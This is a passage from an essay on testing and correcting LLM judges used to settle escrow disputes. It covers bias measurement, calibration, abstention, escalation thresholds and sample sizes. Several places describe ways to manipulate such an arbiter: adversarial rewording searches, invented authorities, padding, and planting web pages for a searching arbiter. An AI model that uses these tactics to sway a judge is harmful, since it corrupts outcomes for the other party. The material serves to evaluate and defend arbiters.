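Rewriting both submissions in one style goes further. In *Beyond the Surface*, this reduced a measure of self-preference from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Larger models started lower, at 3.3% and 2.0%, and also improved. Some preference remained in every case, perhaps because the models also favour their own content.

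A service can also require both sides to argue in a set format. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes an adjudicator that receives each challenge with its rebuttal in such a format and can't see the debaters' assigned personas. It finds for the challenge or the rebuttal, or leaves the point unresolved. Here the buyer's challenge would be that 180 addresses reject mail, and the seller's rebuttal would be that the contract doesn't mention test messages. Padding should help less in this format because every paragraph has to belong to a particular point. But a rigid format could exclude a relevant fact that fits none of its fields.

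The service could also require every factual claim to cite a document that the arbiter can open, which should expose many invented trade standards. This is only a partial remedy, since judges with tools in the experiment by Brown and colleagues often found the truth and then deferred to a false expert. An authentic file may also contain false information, so a log from an independent mail service would be better evidence than the buyer's own log.

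### Shrinking the scores

Two recent methods correct a judge's scores mathematically. The method that Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose doesn't require any human labels. It has four steps:

1. The judge scores a batch of cases.
2. The operator changes one case at a time in ways that shouldn't matter, such as rewording an answer, and measures how far the scores move. The root-mean-square movement is the sensitivity, Δ.
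3. The operator pulls every score towards a common centre, multiplying its distance from the centre by a factor α below 1.
4. The operator adds a small amount of random noise.

The guarantee is that a random change of the kind measured will move the final scores by more than a tolerance τ with probability at most δ. In the standard version, this requires

τ > αΔ√(2/δ)

With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, αΔ has to be below about 0.035. If Δ were 0.1, α could be at most 0.35, which would remove nearly two thirds of the difference between any two scores. The theorem sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum, so its guarantee comes mostly from shrinking the scores.

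Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard. The corrected scores had a correlation of 61–99% with the original rankings. The paper gives the tolerance as 0.5 in most places and 0.05 in one. The correlation measures how much of the original ranking was preserved, not whether the corrected scores are more accurate, and Feuer and colleagues make no claim about accuracy.

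The method is of doubtful benefit to an arbiter that has to name a winner, because pulling both parties' scores towards the same centre never changes which is higher. If bias put the seller ahead, the seller stays ahead unless the random noise reverses the result. The method would matter more to a service that divides the money in proportion to the scores, where it would move sensitive cases towards an even split.

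The guarantee also doesn't hold when a party adapts to the arbiter. It covers random changes to a fixed set of cases, and Feuer and colleagues explicitly exclude cases chosen by an adversary. It covers unknown biases only if their effect is no larger than that of the measured ones. A seller's agent that tries 300 wordings and files the most successful one is searching for exceptions that don't show up in an average.

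### Correcting the judge group by group

*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human labels to find out where a judge's confidence is wrong. Suppose a judge is 70% confident in the longer of two texts, but people prefer the longer text in only 60% of such pairs. The correction lowers the judge's confidence to 60% for that group. For a group *g*, the bias is the largest average error in any band of confidence:

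bias(*g*) = max over bands of |average of (*Y* − *f*)|

*Y* is 1 if people preferred the first text and 0 if not, and *f* is the judge's confidence in that text. In a procedure called multicalibration, a program repeatedly finds groups with large errors and corrects those errors until the remaining ones are small. The program works from the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two texts differ, so it doesn't need a list of biases, but it does better if the operator also labels each pair by order, length and model family.

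The researchers tested this on five collections of human preferences, mainly with Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as judge. The median reduction in error was about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family, compared with at most 36%, 22% and 31% for the competing methods. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, so, unlike shrinking, this method can correct wrong verdicts.

But it needs many decided cases. The remaining position error was 2.8% in the largest collection, which had 73,900 comparisons, and 13.4% in the smallest, which had 709. Labelling the groups reduced the error in the smallest collection only to 12.5%. A new arbitration service would be closer in size to the smallest collection, and would need experts to decide its cases independently before it could correct anything.

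The guarantee applies to future cases that resemble the labelled ones and to biases that the numerical summary captures. It is weaker for rare groups. Parties that learn how the service treats long submissions will write differently, and the correction will be out of date until the service collects new labels. The method also doesn't establish that length caused the judge's errors. The correction could count against a seller that needs a long submission to explain a complicated delivery, because other long submissions were weak.

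### Permission to say that the evidence is insufficient

An arbiter that must pick a winner will pick one even when the record supports neither side. Letting it choose neither helps only if it uses that option. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether judges do so, using claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset whose labels include "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence" as well as "supported" and "refuted". The judges received the evidence that human annotators had collected, so a failed search couldn't explain their mistakes.

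A panel of three older models chose a side on 28 of the 150 claims labelled as conflicting (18.7%). Xu then tested four newer models individually. The main instructions explained at length when to answer "conflicting" and gave three examples, while a neutral version only named and briefly described the four options.

| Judge | Chose a side despite conflicting evidence, detailed instructions | Neutral instructions |
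|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |

Adding an "undecided" option isn't enough. Clear instructions made a large difference, and they didn't make the judges more likely to label one-sided evidence as conflicting. The same judges also chose a side on 9–29% of the claims with too little evidence, although there were only 35 such claims.

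The judges could often identify conflicting evidence when asked about it directly. Xu asked them in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes, and quoted evidence for each direction, for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly chosen a side. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same for 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly chosen a side, they answered yes only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively.

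Making the judge list the evidence for each side before deciding had mixed results. It reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's errors on conflicting claims by 11 percentage points, but raised the share of one-sided claims that the model called conflicting from 9% to 20%. gpt-oss-120b's errors fell by 9 points without a similar increase, and Mistral didn't improve.

These rates depend on the dataset's labels, which may be wrong. Two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims and agreed on only 10. There was no claim that both reviewers thought should stay unresolved.

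An undecided verdict also doesn't settle who gets the money. If the arbiter can't tell whether a mailbox was full, it can rule against the party with the burden of proof, provided the contract assigns that burden. If the meaning of "valid" is unclear, the contract needs a different default, such as a clause that resolves unclear terms against whoever drafted them. Without such rules, the 400 dollars stay in escrow, which helps a buyer that only wants to delay payment.

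### Sending uncertain cases to a human

Arbitova's service calls in a human when the model's confidence is below 0.85. In Xu's three-model panel, 24 of the 28 wrong verdicts on conflicting evidence had an average confidence above 0.85. Confidence averaged 0.90 for those errors and 0.93 for correct verdicts, so no threshold could separate them well. Arbitova uses different models, but the result is still a reason not to choose a threshold just because it sounds high.

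Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use labelled cases to choose the judge's confidence threshold. For each possible threshold, they count the verdicts the judge would issue and the errors among them, then calculate an upper limit for the true error rate. They keep the threshold at which the judge issues the most verdicts with this limit still below a target. If the judge isn't confident enough, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still unsure, it abstains and flags the case for human review.

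To guarantee with 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted verdicts are wrong, a service needs 59 accepted test cases with no errors, 93 with one error, or 124 with two. These figures assume that the operator fixed the threshold for accepting verdicts in advance. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best weakens the guarantee, and Badshah and colleagues report a stricter version that accounts for this.

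The experiments used small judges on factual questions and didn't include the human reviews. On one set of questions, the largest judge accepted only about 45% of cases without searching, even with a 20% error target. The method also assumes that future cases come from the same population as the test cases. A party can undermine that assumption by learning to write submissions that make the arbiter confident. If the arbiter searches the web, a party might plant a page for it to find.

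*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) checks such promises by repeating the procedure and counting how often human agreement reaches the promised level. An arbitration service could publish the same figure. The service has to set the threshold using its own type of case, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) does when it sends uncertain cases to a stronger model. On prose with no reference answer, all the language-model judges in that paper performed close to chance but were still confident. Judges may have the same problem in disputes over what a contract means.

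The right threshold also depends on what a review costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, weighs the cost of an undetected error against the cost of a reviewer's time. If a wrong verdict costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and the reviewer catches a share *h* of errors, then a case with probability *e* of being wrong is worth reviewing if

*ehL* > *c*

If 400 dollars is at stake, a review costs 40 dollars and the reviewer catches every error, the service should escalate any case where the verdict has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the cutoff is 20%. This calculation ignores cases where the reviewer overturns a correct verdict.

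### Is the human review more than a signature?

Forty dollars pays for 12 minutes of a reviewer's time at 200 dollars an hour. That might be enough to notice that an award doesn't account for the buyer's log, but not to study the log and form an independent view of the contract. A reviewer who starts from a finished draft may also accept its framing, as models did when they saw an earlier score.

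A high approval rate could mean either good drafts or inattentive reviewers. To tell which, the service could occasionally give reviewers drafts with deliberate errors and count how many they catch, which also gives an estimate of *h*. On a sample of cases, reviewers could record their own verdict before seeing the model's. If only verdicts below a confidence threshold go to review, reviewers won't see the model's confident mistakes, so the service should also send them some confident verdicts chosen at random.

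### Building a test for an arbiter

The best starting point is the validation protocol of Norman and colleagues, which has five requirements:

- Report agreement corrected for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, as the main result.
- Run each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
- Repeat each case at least three times at temperature zero, with stored answers switched off.
- Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
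- If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

An arbiter needs a stricter version of the protocol. In evenly balanced 400-dollar disputes, a position bias of 0.10 makes the favored position worth 80 dollars more per case than the other. The protocol also includes no adversary. A service should test the exact model, settings and prompt that will decide its cases.

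The test also needs disputes with known answers, which researchers can construct. For instance, they could create 2,000 addresses of which exactly 1,820 accept mail, then write a clear contract and a set of logs, some of them incomplete. Equal numbers of cases should favour each side, and some should have "undecided" as the right answer. Real disputes are a useful supplement. Wen and colleagues concluded that disputes on Polymarket came mostly from changing evidence, inconsistent reports and late confirmation, not from unclear rules. A test consisting only of vague contracts would miss these problems.

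The arbiter then decides each case several times, with one change at a time.

| Change | What stays the same | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the submissions | Every word | The winner changes |
| Swap the model families that write the two submissions | Facts, evidence and each side's position | A family wins more often before its own arbiter than before others |
| Pad one submission to about three times its length | Facts and arguments | The padded side's win rate changes |
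| Add an invented standard or expert to one submission | Everything else | The verdict moves towards that side |
| Run the case again | Everything | The winner changes |

Testers should add the padding and the false authority to each side's case in turn, including the side that deserves to win. The test for whether an arbiter favours its own model family needs arbiters from several families, to distinguish favouritism from a preference for better writing.

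### How many cases?

An operator might want to detect a tilt of five percentage points, such as sellers winning 52.5% of cases when their submission comes first and 47.5% when it comes second. If each order is tested on separate cases, the rule of thumb used earlier gives about 1,600 cases per order, or 3,200 in total.

Using the same cases in both orders is much more efficient. Score each case +1 if the change moves the verdict to the seller, −1 if it moves the verdict to the buyer, and 0 if the winner stays the same. The average score is the tilt, *d*. If the winner changes in a share *R* of cases, the variance of the score is approximately *R*. For an 80% chance of detecting the tilt at the 5% significance level, the number of cases is

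*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × *R*/*d*² ≈ 8*R*/*d*²

| Share of verdicts that change | Cases needed to detect a five-point tilt |
|---|---|
| 10% | 320 |
| 17.3%, the average for order swaps on JudgeBench | about 550 |
| 36.7%, Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench | about 1,170 |

The tilt can't be larger than the share of verdicts that change, so an arbiter whose verdicts truly change in only 2% of cases can't have a five-point tilt.

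Two results from earlier experiments fit the formula. Soumik estimated that 400 cases could detect differences of 4 to 5 points, which is what the formula gives if about 10% of verdicts change. Between the two versions of Claude that decided Lemon's claims, 11% of verdicts changed and the tilt was 9 points. Detecting a tilt that size takes about 108 cases, and the researchers had 99.

A fair arbiter that takes five tests at the 5% level has up to about a 23% chance of failing at least one by accident. Using a 1% level for each test reduces this to about 5% but requires roughly one and a half times as many cases. At an assumed three cents per model call, running 800 cases three times under each of five conditions would cost 360 dollars.

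Expert verdicts cost much more, but most tests for bias don't need them, because they compare the arbiter's verdicts with one another. Measuring accuracy means comparing the arbiter's verdicts with the experts'. If the arbiter is right about 80% of the time, around 250 cases with reliable answers would be enough to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points.

Tests that make only a fixed set of changes to submissions underestimate what a determined party can do. A separate team should have an agent repeatedly revise submissions to sway the arbiter, for as long as a large seller might, and then test the most effective revisions on new cases. The test cases have to stay secret, or developers and parties will tune their models to them.

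The operator should repeat the full test after each model update or hosting change. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes alter hosted models without notice. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and cases, and the verdicts differed on 62 of 279 claims, or 22%. Rerunning 100 cases every week would catch some unannounced changes, but if 10% of verdicts changed, it would reliably detect only tilts of about nine points or more. Detecting a five-point tilt would require the full test.
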